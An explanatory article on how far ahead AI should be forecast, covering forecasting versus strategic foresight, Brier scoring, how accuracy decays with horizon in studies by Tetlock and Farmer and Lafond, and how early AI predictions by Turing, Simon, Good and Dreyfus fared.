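# How Far Ahead to Forecast AI: Century-Scale Foresight and Near-Term Specialist Analysis

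## The dispute and the terms it uses

Governments, companies and researchers make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) based partly on how they expect it to develop. Their forecasts may cover the next year or two, the rest of the century, or several centuries. People disagree about which ones should inform decisions and who is qualified to make those forecasts.

AI forecasters might ask whether any robot will be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house without human help by the end of 2027. They might also ask who or what will hold political power in 2200.

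Roboticists are an obvious group to ask about the wiring question, since they know what current machines can and cannot do with a cable and a junction box. Someone with a good record of forecasting elections and oil prices might also claim expertise, arguing that engineers are too close to their own projects. More groups can claim expertise about the year 2200. Historians know how power has changed hands over long periods, and some philosophers have spent careers on what minds unlike ours might do. An AI researcher can reply that all of this is guesswork without understanding the machines. A sceptic can reply that nobody, including the AI researcher, has any authority on the subject and that ministers should not spend time on it.

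### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

A forecast is a claim about a future outcome, with a date and usually a probability, that someone can later score against what happened. How easily it can be scored depends a good deal on its wording. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser's study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares old predictions. One from 1980 put the world's population at 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check against population figures. One from 1964 had automation advancing by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which is harder to score because it is unclear whether a machine that only does well on IQ tests would count. The wiring question would also need more detail, such as the type of house and who inspects the work, and the question about 2200 would need far more.

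The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. For someone answering in December 2026, the wiring question has a horizon of about a year, and the power question has one of about 173 years. There is no agreed line between short and long horizons, though Muehlhauser follows a common convention in counting ten years or more as long-range. The dispute over AI is mostly about whether to forecast the next few years or many decades or centuries ahead, and the wide range in between gets rather little attention.

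A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, written to explore its consequences. Its writers need not believe it will happen. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents a set of scenarios for policymakers. The think tank's staff began with 25 factors that might shape AI's course and cut them to nine, including whether AI agents at least triple the speed of AI research and whether one developer leads its rivals by a year. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gave them 512 combinations. They discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types of future. One discarded combination had powerful, freely downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale. The staff dropped it because misuse gave policymakers more to prepare for, not because they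 thought it unlikely. That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios, but it would be indefensible in a forecast.

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible long-run futures in order to improve present decisions. Its methods include scenario planning; horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change; and back-casting, which starts from a desirable or undesirable future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there or avoid it. Foresight differs from forecasting most clearly in how it is judged, since a forecast is tested against what happens and foresight by whether it helped somebody make a better decision. OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for senior officials, describes forecasting as an attempt to predict a single correct version of the future. This overstates the difference, because a forecaster who gives three outcomes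 probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has also considered several futures.

A specialist has trained and worked in the subject of the forecast. A generalist forecasts or analyses across many subjects without training in the one at issue. The best-known generalists are superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, whose name comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. These labels depend on the question, so a roboticist who is a specialist on whether robots can wire houses is arguably a generalist on political power in 2200.

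### How to score a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy for forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster puts 90% on the claim that no robot will be able to wire a house by the end of 2027. If none can, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If one can, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. For a set of $N$ forecasts, the score is the average:

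$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ the outcome. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the measure for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He counted the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scale runs from 0 to 2, double the modern one for yes-or-no questions.

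Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs, and squaring the error achieves this. A forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely and says so expects a score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Rounding up to 100% gives an expected score of 0.10, which is worse. In general, someone who believes $q$ but states $p$ expects a score of $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p$ equals $q$.

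A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters therefore compare their scores with a simple baseline, often the base rate, which is how often an event of the same kind has happened in the past. Skill is the improvement over that baseline. Brier worked through ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale, a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored 0.095. Finding a base rate requires a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the present one. A reference class is easy to choose for rain but hard to choose for a forecast of who will hold power in 2200, and no one will be able to score that forecast for 173 years.

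### Accuracy, authority and usefulness

Arguments about AI's future often treat three separate questions as one: how close long-run claims come to the truth (accuracy), whose judgment is best (authority), and whether an inaccurate claim can still improve a decision (usefulness).

An exchange from July 2017 involved questions of authority, accuracy and precaution. Elon Musk had called for governments to regulate AI before it was too late, and Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reported that several roboticists answered him at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of the field, questioned the authority of the people giving such warnings, saying that they "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". Brooks and executives from Amazon and Toyota also suggested that AI was at an embryonic stage, which bears on whether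 Musk's view of AI was accurate. Neither point settles whether some regulation would have been a sensible precaution in 2017 even if Musk's view was wrong.

These questions can have different answers. Everyone may be poor at predicting 2200, but some people may still be better at it than others. Hospital managers who rehearse for a flood that never comes may still learn that their backup generator is in the basement, where a flood would reach it. An accurate forecast doesn't help a person who would have done the same thing without it. Meteorologists had met a version of this problem by 1950, when Brier recorded the complaint that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful.

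It is also less clear who has authority on the subject than the exchange at MIT suggested. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mainly about history and philosophy. The disputed points include whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. They conclude that the debate needs more political theorists and philosophers, including philosophers of history, science and technology. If they are right, AI specialists cannot claim sole authority on the subject. That does not mean the philosophers and political theorists can see further ahead, since it is possible that nobody has the relevant expertise.

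### The near-term view as an argument

The near-term view is the position that only specialist analysis of the next few years should guide decisions about AI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to stating it outright: its author wants readers to dismiss long-range forecasts that carry low confidence and to attend to harms that people can observe today. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

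1. The accuracy of forecasts falls as the horizon lengthens, until little skill is left.
2. The people who know present AI systems best are also the best judges of AI's future.
3. Estimates that nobody can ground in evidence or check against outcomes should not guide policy.
4. Waiting until people know more costs little.

Defenders of the premise about horizons need only claim that long-run forecasters are no more accurate than a crude baseline, not that they are always wrong. Fisher and Severini place the philosopher Margaret Boden among the "strong" sceptics, who hold that long-term predictions about technology are either meaningless or a worse use of effort than shorter-term ones. They add the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his own analysis of AI's effects to ten years and doubted forecasts that went further.

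The premise about specialists concerns their authority, and it has a modest form and a strong one. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues defend the modest form. They write that AI researchers' familiarity with the technology and its past puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, though they may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces at work. The near-term view needs the strong form, which holds that outsiders have nothing to add. But the careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that a person can publish AI papers by knowing one type of algorithm well and still be a poor judge of trends across the field.

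Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the "AI as Normal Technology" position, have made the best-known case for the premise about ungrounded estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue against basing policy on numerical estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. A forecaster can defend such an estimate to a sceptic by citing similar past cases or a trustworthy model of how the event would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for extinction by AI, which leaves personal judgment, and they hold that a government owes its citizens better reasons than that before it restricts them. Their claim is narrower than the near-term view, since they do not object to such forecasting as academic work and allow that companies may find it helpful.

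The premise about waiting gets the least explicit defence. The roboticists of 2017 came close to defending it, since an embryonic technology would seem to leave time to make rules later. Yet the argument fails without it, because even a shaky warning might justify acting now if the harm would be permanent or a precaution would take decades to build. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that concrete evidence of existential risks may arrive too late.

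### The long-run view and the positions in between

The long-run view is that thinking about AI over many decades or centuries can also usefully guide decisions. Its defenders deny at least one of the four premises. They may argue that some features of the future change slowly enough to be foreseen, or that knowledge of today's systems is a poor guide to society several generations from now. Some answer the demand for grounded estimates by saying that an official who refuses to state a rough probability will still act on an unstated one. Others stress that some choices are hard to undo, such as letting the public download a model, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

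The long-run side needs to refute only one step of the opposing argument, but doing so would not always support the long-run view. If generalists turn out to judge AI better than AI researchers do, that would change whom to ask about wiring a house in 2027, but it would not make 2200 any easier to predict. If waiting is harmful, long-run guidance would be very useful if anyone had it, but that is no reason to think anyone does.

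Many people hold mixed positions. The OECD guide, like a near-term sceptic, says that trying to predict the future has limited benefit when uncertainty is high, but it still urges governments to study long-run futures because claims about them can be useful even when their accuracy is doubtful.

Generalists often make short-term forecasts, and specialists sometimes make long-term ones. Superforecasters are generalists, but Muehlhauser notes that most questions in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which identified them through forecasting tournaments, had horizons of only one to six months. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, calls superforecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Specialists do answer century-scale questions when asked. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about the "full automation of labor",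 the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2116, 93 years after the survey.

Brooks, who in 2017 faulted Musk's side for not working in AI, also reasons over long periods. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he argued that a technology needs more than fifty years of continuous large-scale use to reshape the world's economy. In an interview quoted in the blog post *best thing i read this week* (2025), he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, "could be 300 years away".

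## How accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead

The near-term view is based on the premise that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, until little skill remains. Almost everyone accepts that accuracy falls, but the argument depends on how fast it falls and whether the rate is the same for every subject. Politics and general technology are good places to check because people have made dated forecasts about them for decades, and many of those dates have passed.

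### Why errors grow

An analyst who forecasts the price of solar panels can expect surprises every year, such as a factory fire or a cheaper way of cutting silicon. If each year's price starts from where the last one ended, the effects of these surprises accumulate. Some cancel out, so the typical error grows only with the square root of the horizon. At 25 years it is about five times the one-year error, which is large but still leaves the forecast some value.

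A mistake about the average rate of change accumulates over time. Suppose someone forecasts that an economy will grow at a continuous rate of 2% a year, and it actually grows at 2.5%. After $t$ years the economy is larger than the forecast by a factor of $e^{0.005t}$. The gap is about 2.5% after 5 years, 13% after 25 and 65% after 100. Ordinary booms and slumps would hide the mistake for the first few years.

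Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how these two kinds of error combine. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by the same average amount each year plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and projects it $\tau$ years ahead. The expected squared error, measured against the size of a typical yearly shock, is then:

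$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Inside the brackets, $\tau$ comes from the shocks and $\tau^2/m$ from the error in the estimated drift. (The fraction in front accounts for having to estimate the size of the shocks too, and is close to 1 when the record is long.) The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. With 30 years of data, shocks add 5 units of squared error to a five-year forecast, and drift error adds less than 1. In a hundred-year forecast, shocks add 100 and drift error adds 333. So the accuracy of a forecast that extends a trend far beyond its recorded history depends mostly on how well the trend was measured.

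Farmer and Lafond tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each past date, they fitted a trend to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew about as fast as the theory implied, once they allowed for each year's change tending to resemble the last. One weakness is that they had excluded 13 other technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs showed no clear decline over the whole record. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known which ones to exclude. However, they report that their basic results did not depend much on which data they included.

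Some systems also magnify small errors in what the forecaster knows about the present. In weather, the standard example, a slightly wrong temperature reading throws off tomorrow's forecast a little and next week's a lot, until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Suppose the error doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather ten times as precisely would then extend the forecast by less than a week, because the error grows tenfold in about 3.3 doublings. Studying the present very closely is therefore of little help in seeing far ahead in such systems. Some questions about the same system can still be answered years in advance. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2040, but Paris will almost certainly be warmer that July than that January.

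Finally, the process being forecast can change, so that past data stop applying. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an account of several forecasting studies in the trade publication New Space Economy, gives an example from energy. American forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often allowed too little for surprises such as the efficiency gains that followed the 1970s oil embargoes. A change of this kind does more harm than an ordinary shock because it invalidates the error bars as well as the forecast. The forecaster calculated the error bars from the old process, so they don't account for the chance that it might end.

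Farmer and Lafond's cost data contained several breaks, but they concluded that these were not large or common enough to invalidate their method. This is reassuring for forecasts of the cost of established products over 20 years or less. It is weak evidence about forecasts over a century, which allows much more time for breaks to occur.

### How risk accumulates

How much more time matters can be calculated. If an event has probability $f$ of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ years is:

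$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, use nuclear war to illustrate how risk accumulates over time. If the risk were a constant 1% a year, a figure they do not claim is right, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 63.4%. They argue that people often get this wrong by adding up the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or by averaging them, which gives 1%.

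The same formula applies to breaks. A break with a 1% annual chance has only a 4.9% chance of occurring within five years, but it is more likely than not to occur within a century.

A longer horizon can also make a forecast more reliable. An event with a 10% chance each year probably won't happen next year, but it is almost certain to happen within a century. Forecasting is harder when the probability over the whole period is not close to 0% or 100%. For example, if an event's annual risk is known only to be between 0.5% and 2%, its risk over a century could be anywhere from 39% to 87%.

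A forecaster's Brier score can get worse over longer horizons even when the forecaster knows just as much. Someone who knows that the annual risk of an event is exactly 1% can expect a score of about 0.05 on a five-year question and 0.23 on a hundred-year question, because the outcome over a century is close to a coin toss. A rising Brier score therefore doesn't prove that skill is disappearing, and it is more useful to compare forecasts with a baseline at the same horizon.

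### What Expert Political Judgment measured

Sceptics of long-range forecasting often cite Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, which collected specialists' forecasts about some 60 countries in the late twentieth century. Tetlock asked, for example, whether a party would keep its majority through the next two elections, or whether a country's economic growth would speed up over the next five years. Most results in his 2005 book on the project are for forecasts one to five years ahead.

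The specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields. On changes of leader, policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a simple projection of the base rate. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the subject. The project could not have shown that forecasting is futile beyond about five years, although some readers claim it did. Tetlock and colleagues say it presented no data bearing directly on that question. A few ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, but Tetlock pooled them with the three- and five-year ones.

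Tetlock contributed to the misreading by writing, in a later book with Dan Gardner, that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser quotes this line in his review for Open Philanthropy, but when he checked the original scores, he found a smaller decline than he had expected. Tetlock had measured discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. On his scale, the specialists' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at one to two years and about 13% at the longer horizons. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. For the non-specialists, that gap shrank slightly as the horizon grew.

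Tetlock found that specialists were not very accurate at short horizons and only slightly less accurate at long ones. This is a problem for the near-term view, because its defenders want to trust specialists at those short horizons.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock also asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts reached its end date in 2022, and the 2024 paper scores them. Both groups estimated the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power, and back the declaration with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered similar questions about 40 possible border changes and secessions.

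Tetlock and colleagues chose borders and nuclear status to give long-range forecasting a chance of success, since both change slowly and for reasons that are at least partly understandable. They wanted questions where between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, so that predicting no change would usually, but not always, be right. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including those about secession in Sudan and the border between Russia and Ukraine.

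The table below shows the Brier scores. The base-rate column gives the score a forecaster would have received by assigning every case a probability equal to the observed frequency. This baseline is hard to beat because no one could have known that frequency in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Base rate | Specialists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
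| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists on nuclear proliferation did clearly better than non-specialists, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, against 52% from non-specialists, and they gave lower probabilities to the countries that did not. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, averaging 0.097 against the non-specialists' 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

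Error also grew 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear status, by about 0.005 a year against 0.002. Outcomes getting closer to 50-50 could account for part of the growth in error, but not for the difference between the subjects, because the base-rate score worsened by the same 0.08 for both between 5 and 25 years. Over the same period, the forecasters' error grew by about 0.09 on borders and 0.04 on nuclear status. At 25 years, their border forecasts were only slightly better than the base rate, while the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the base rate.

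Most forecasters' probabilities rose more slowly over longer periods than a constant risk would imply. If a country has a 20% chance of change in five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance in ten years and a 67% chance in 25. Proliferation specialists' answers came closest to this pattern.

The study has serious weaknesses, and Tetlock and colleagues list most of them. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were proliferation specialists, and only 11 of the 1997 group. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale had steps of 0.1, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to call it zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they biased the test by asking fairly easy questions about a calm period of history.

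Another reason for caution about the specialists' lead is that the 126 scores in the statistical test come from only 42 questions, each asked at three horizons, and every nuclear declaration came from one of three countries. A correct hunch about South Asia would therefore have improved many of the scores. One forecaster wrote in 1997, "I worry about South Asia and North Korea", and the pattern of answers suggests that other specialists shared the worry. This may have been real insight, but it is hard to tell from three countries.

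Luck matters even more for rare disasters. In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Specialists said 5% and non-specialists said 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. One outcome isn't enough to tell which estimate was closer to the real risk.

Even so, the results count against the claim that no one can forecast world politics 25 years ahead, because someone did so on questions that were easy but not trivial.

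### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser tried to assess long-range accuracy using a larger set of old forecasts, but he learned little. Vague wording made some forecasts hard to check, and even precise ones caused problems. A forecast from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Checking it requires deciding what counts as a city, and the available population figures did not cover the year 2000.

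Most of the old forecasters also failed to say how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result after claiming 50% confidence but a terrible one after claiming 90%. The forecasts usually had no baseline either, such as a poll of educated people at the time, so no one can now tell which predictions were bold and which were obvious. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers.

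Muehlhauser commissioned a study of several hundred long-range forecasts, but its scoring was flawed because the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, one forecaster correctly described the antennas that three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers marked this wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the researchers marked the forecast wrong because the figure had passed 55% in 1985, slightly earlier than their rules allowed.

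These problems weaken the case for long-range forecasting, since its defenders cannot point to a good track record, but they equally weaken any claim that the record shows it to be useless.

### The hit rates of old technology forecasts

Studies of past technology forecasts report widely different accuracy rates. The best-known set of predictions is a list of 100 innovations in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of eight experts assess the list, and they judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000. The panel gave high marks to the predictions of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business. It gave some of its lowest marks to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

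Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts came true, far fewer than they seem to have expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. That wording is ambiguous, but they also listed "less likely" innovations separately and would accept odds of up to five to one in favour of those, which implies more than 83% confidence in the main list. A forecaster who gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and saw 45 come true would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

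About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication came true, but in every other field fewer than half did. Albright suggests that computing already had a steady trend of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which made its progress easier to predict. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who had projected recent progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and that they would have expected too little only in electronics. Some predictions failed for reasons unrelated to engineering. Kay notes that automated grocery stores were technically feasible, but people did not want them.

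Military forecasts seem to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s, mostly for 2020. The sources ranged from a think-tank report to an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The average score was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for sensing, communication and other information technology, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

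By contrast, Kott and Perconti cite a success rate of only 14% for technology forecasts more than ten years ahead. That figure comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found a rate of about 38% for horizons of up to ten years. These figures measure something different from those above, so the gap doesn't mean that either set is badly wrong.

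Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened no more than 30% of the horizon before or after the predicted year. A forecast made in 1996 that some weapon would exist in 2020 has a horizon of 24 years, so the weapon would have to appear between about 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2005, the forecast would fail under this rule, but Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because the weapon existed by 2020. Kott and Perconti were also generous in accepting a working prototype anywhere in the world and in removing the forecasters' caveats. They could not penalise forecasters for failing to mention important technologies, a gap they acknowledge.

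A score of 0.76 is therefore good evidence that 1990s military writers had a fair idea of what engineers would be able to build, but it provides little evidence about whether they knew when. Similarly, Fye and colleagues found that expert judgment produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods, such as projecting a trend, were better at getting the date right. Of their nine factors, only horizon and method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

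How far ahead a forecast reaches still leaves much of its accuracy unexplained. New Space Economy describes a related study, done for the US Department of Defense, that checked 1,055 forecasts. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones, but the researchers could not build a model that used a forecast's features to predict whether it would be accurate.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of American predictions with what followed. Less than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which matters especially for policy because governments usually care more about the effects.

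All of these rates depend on who judges the predictions. Dan Luu graded the predictions of several well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil an accuracy rate of 7%. Kurzweil had graded himself at 86%.

### Different limits for different subjects

The evidence suggests that accuracy tends to fall as forecasts reach further ahead, though there are exceptions. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, checked the forecasts that Open Philanthropy's staff make about their grants and found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. However, staff write their own questions, so they may have chosen easier ones for distant dates.

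The near-term view depends on the claim that forecasting skill runs out after a few years, which is true only for some subjects. How long skill lasts can also depend on who is forecasting. According to Muehlhauser, ordinary participants in Tetlock's later tournaments did about as well as chance a little over a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did four months before the close.

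Tetlock and colleagues estimated the limits of forecasting by fitting a curve to the forecast scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extending it. On this projection, border forecasts become no better than answering 50% to every question just after 50 years, while proliferation specialists still do better than that at 100 years. These are long extrapolations from three points, and answering 50% is a very poor strategy for rare events. At 25 years, predicting that no border would change scored 0.23, and using the base rate scored 0.17. Compared with the base rate, the border forecasts had almost no skill left by 25 years.

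So even for a single subject, the limit depends on the baseline. None of these studies supports the near-term view if it sets the limit at five or ten years for every subject. They also give limited support to the long-run view, because the scored forecasts mostly stop at about 30 years, so a claim about 2126 has to rest on something other than a track record.

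## Predictions about AI made decades in advance

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. Few of the early forecasters gave probabilities, but we can usually tell whether they were right and, if not, roughly how far off they were.

### The early optimists

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, machines would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. No program could manage this in 2000, and the prediction took about 75 years to come true. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin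 Bergen, reports five-minute tests in which interrogators correctly picked out OpenAI's GPT-4.5 only 27% of the time when it had instructions to adopt a human persona.

Turing also expected that by 2000 "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". In 2000, many people would still have disputed that machines think, and some might today.

Turing correctly predicted how computers would grow but underestimated how much storage they would need to play the imitation game well. He guessed that a billion binary digits, about 125 megabytes, would be enough, and an ordinary desktop computer had that much by 2000. Llama 3.1, which met his standard in Jones and Bergen's tests, consists of 405 billion numbers and needs several thousand times that much storage.

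Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The prediction was badly wrong in 1985 and is still false in 2026. Simon had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

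The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more careful. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he thought it "more probable than not" that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would be built in the twentieth century. No such machine was built in that time. If Good meant 55%, his Brier score is 0.30, while someone 95% sure would have scored 0.90.

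Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". A weak version of this feedback now exists, though it is far from an explosion. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the AI developer Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

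Two forecasts from around 2000 have not come due. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". Whether he is right depends on the version of the test, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012) are too generous in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* when they cite this as a prediction that can be checked without rewording. By Turing's five-minute standard, a computer passed about four years before Kurzweil's deadline. In 2002, however, Kurzweil made a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a much harder version, in which each judge spends two hours with each contestant.

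Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, formed a similar view at about the same time. Roughly a decade later he described his forecast for human-level AI as "a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025". The year he thought most likely, 2025, has now passed, but this is only weak evidence against his forecast, since he also gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050.

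### The early sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. Two years before Simon's deadline, he wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." This was a reasonable description of the programs of 1965, but people often remember it as a prediction that computers would never play well, and add that a program beat Dreyfus in 1967.

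Dreyfus's bolder forecast was that digital computers could not translate languages or recognise distorted patterns, because people do these things using know-how that nobody can write down as rules. He was right about the know-how, and programs made of hand-written rules made little progress on these tasks for decades. But his forecast was wrong, because computers now do both by learning from examples.

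The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He found that no part of it had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He blamed much of this on combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with every extra step. This was a fair assessment of AI in 1973, and the British government cut the field's funding. Lighthill also expected the field to split into practical automation and the study of the brain, and saw little of value in the general-purpose robotics that was supposed to connect them. He gave no date, so this prediction is hard to score, but it looks wrong. Engineers now use the same kinds of neural network for translation, image recognition and predicting the shapes of proteins.

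Sceptics who named a date could miss by as much as Simon did. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", but it took 19 years. Most sceptics said only "never" or "not soon", which may be why fewer of their failures are famous.

### What held up, and who gets remembered

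Both sides predicted dates poorly, but some of their claims about direction and mechanism were more accurate. Turing proposed building a program like a child's mind and teaching it, which is closer to how developers now make AI than any of Simon's work in 1965. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rely on "a very large artificial neural net", as the leading models of 2026 do.

Good's remarks on neural networks are limited evidence of foresight, because neural networks were already fashionable when he wrote. He also suggested using tiny radio transmitters to connect the network, which nobody does and which admirers of the paper tend not to mention. Claims without dates also can't be proved wrong by a deadline, and anyone reading a long old paper in 2026 can pick out the sentences that turned out well. Such claims would count as a track record only if somebody listed all of them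 before checking any.

The forecasters are also a selected group. People quote Simon because he was so wrong. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* concludes from five case studies, including Dreyfus and Kurzweil, that experts are generally overconfident. This may be true, but five famous cases can't establish it.

There is some evidence that early optimism about AI may have been concentrated among people who made public predictions. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* from AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasting, contains six public predictions made before 1980. All six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole dataset, a result that had only a 1.6% probability of happening by chance. The AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the early 1970s, and AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary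 AI Predictions* finds that they were apparently more pessimistic than those six. It is hard to say by how much, because Michie seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty years.

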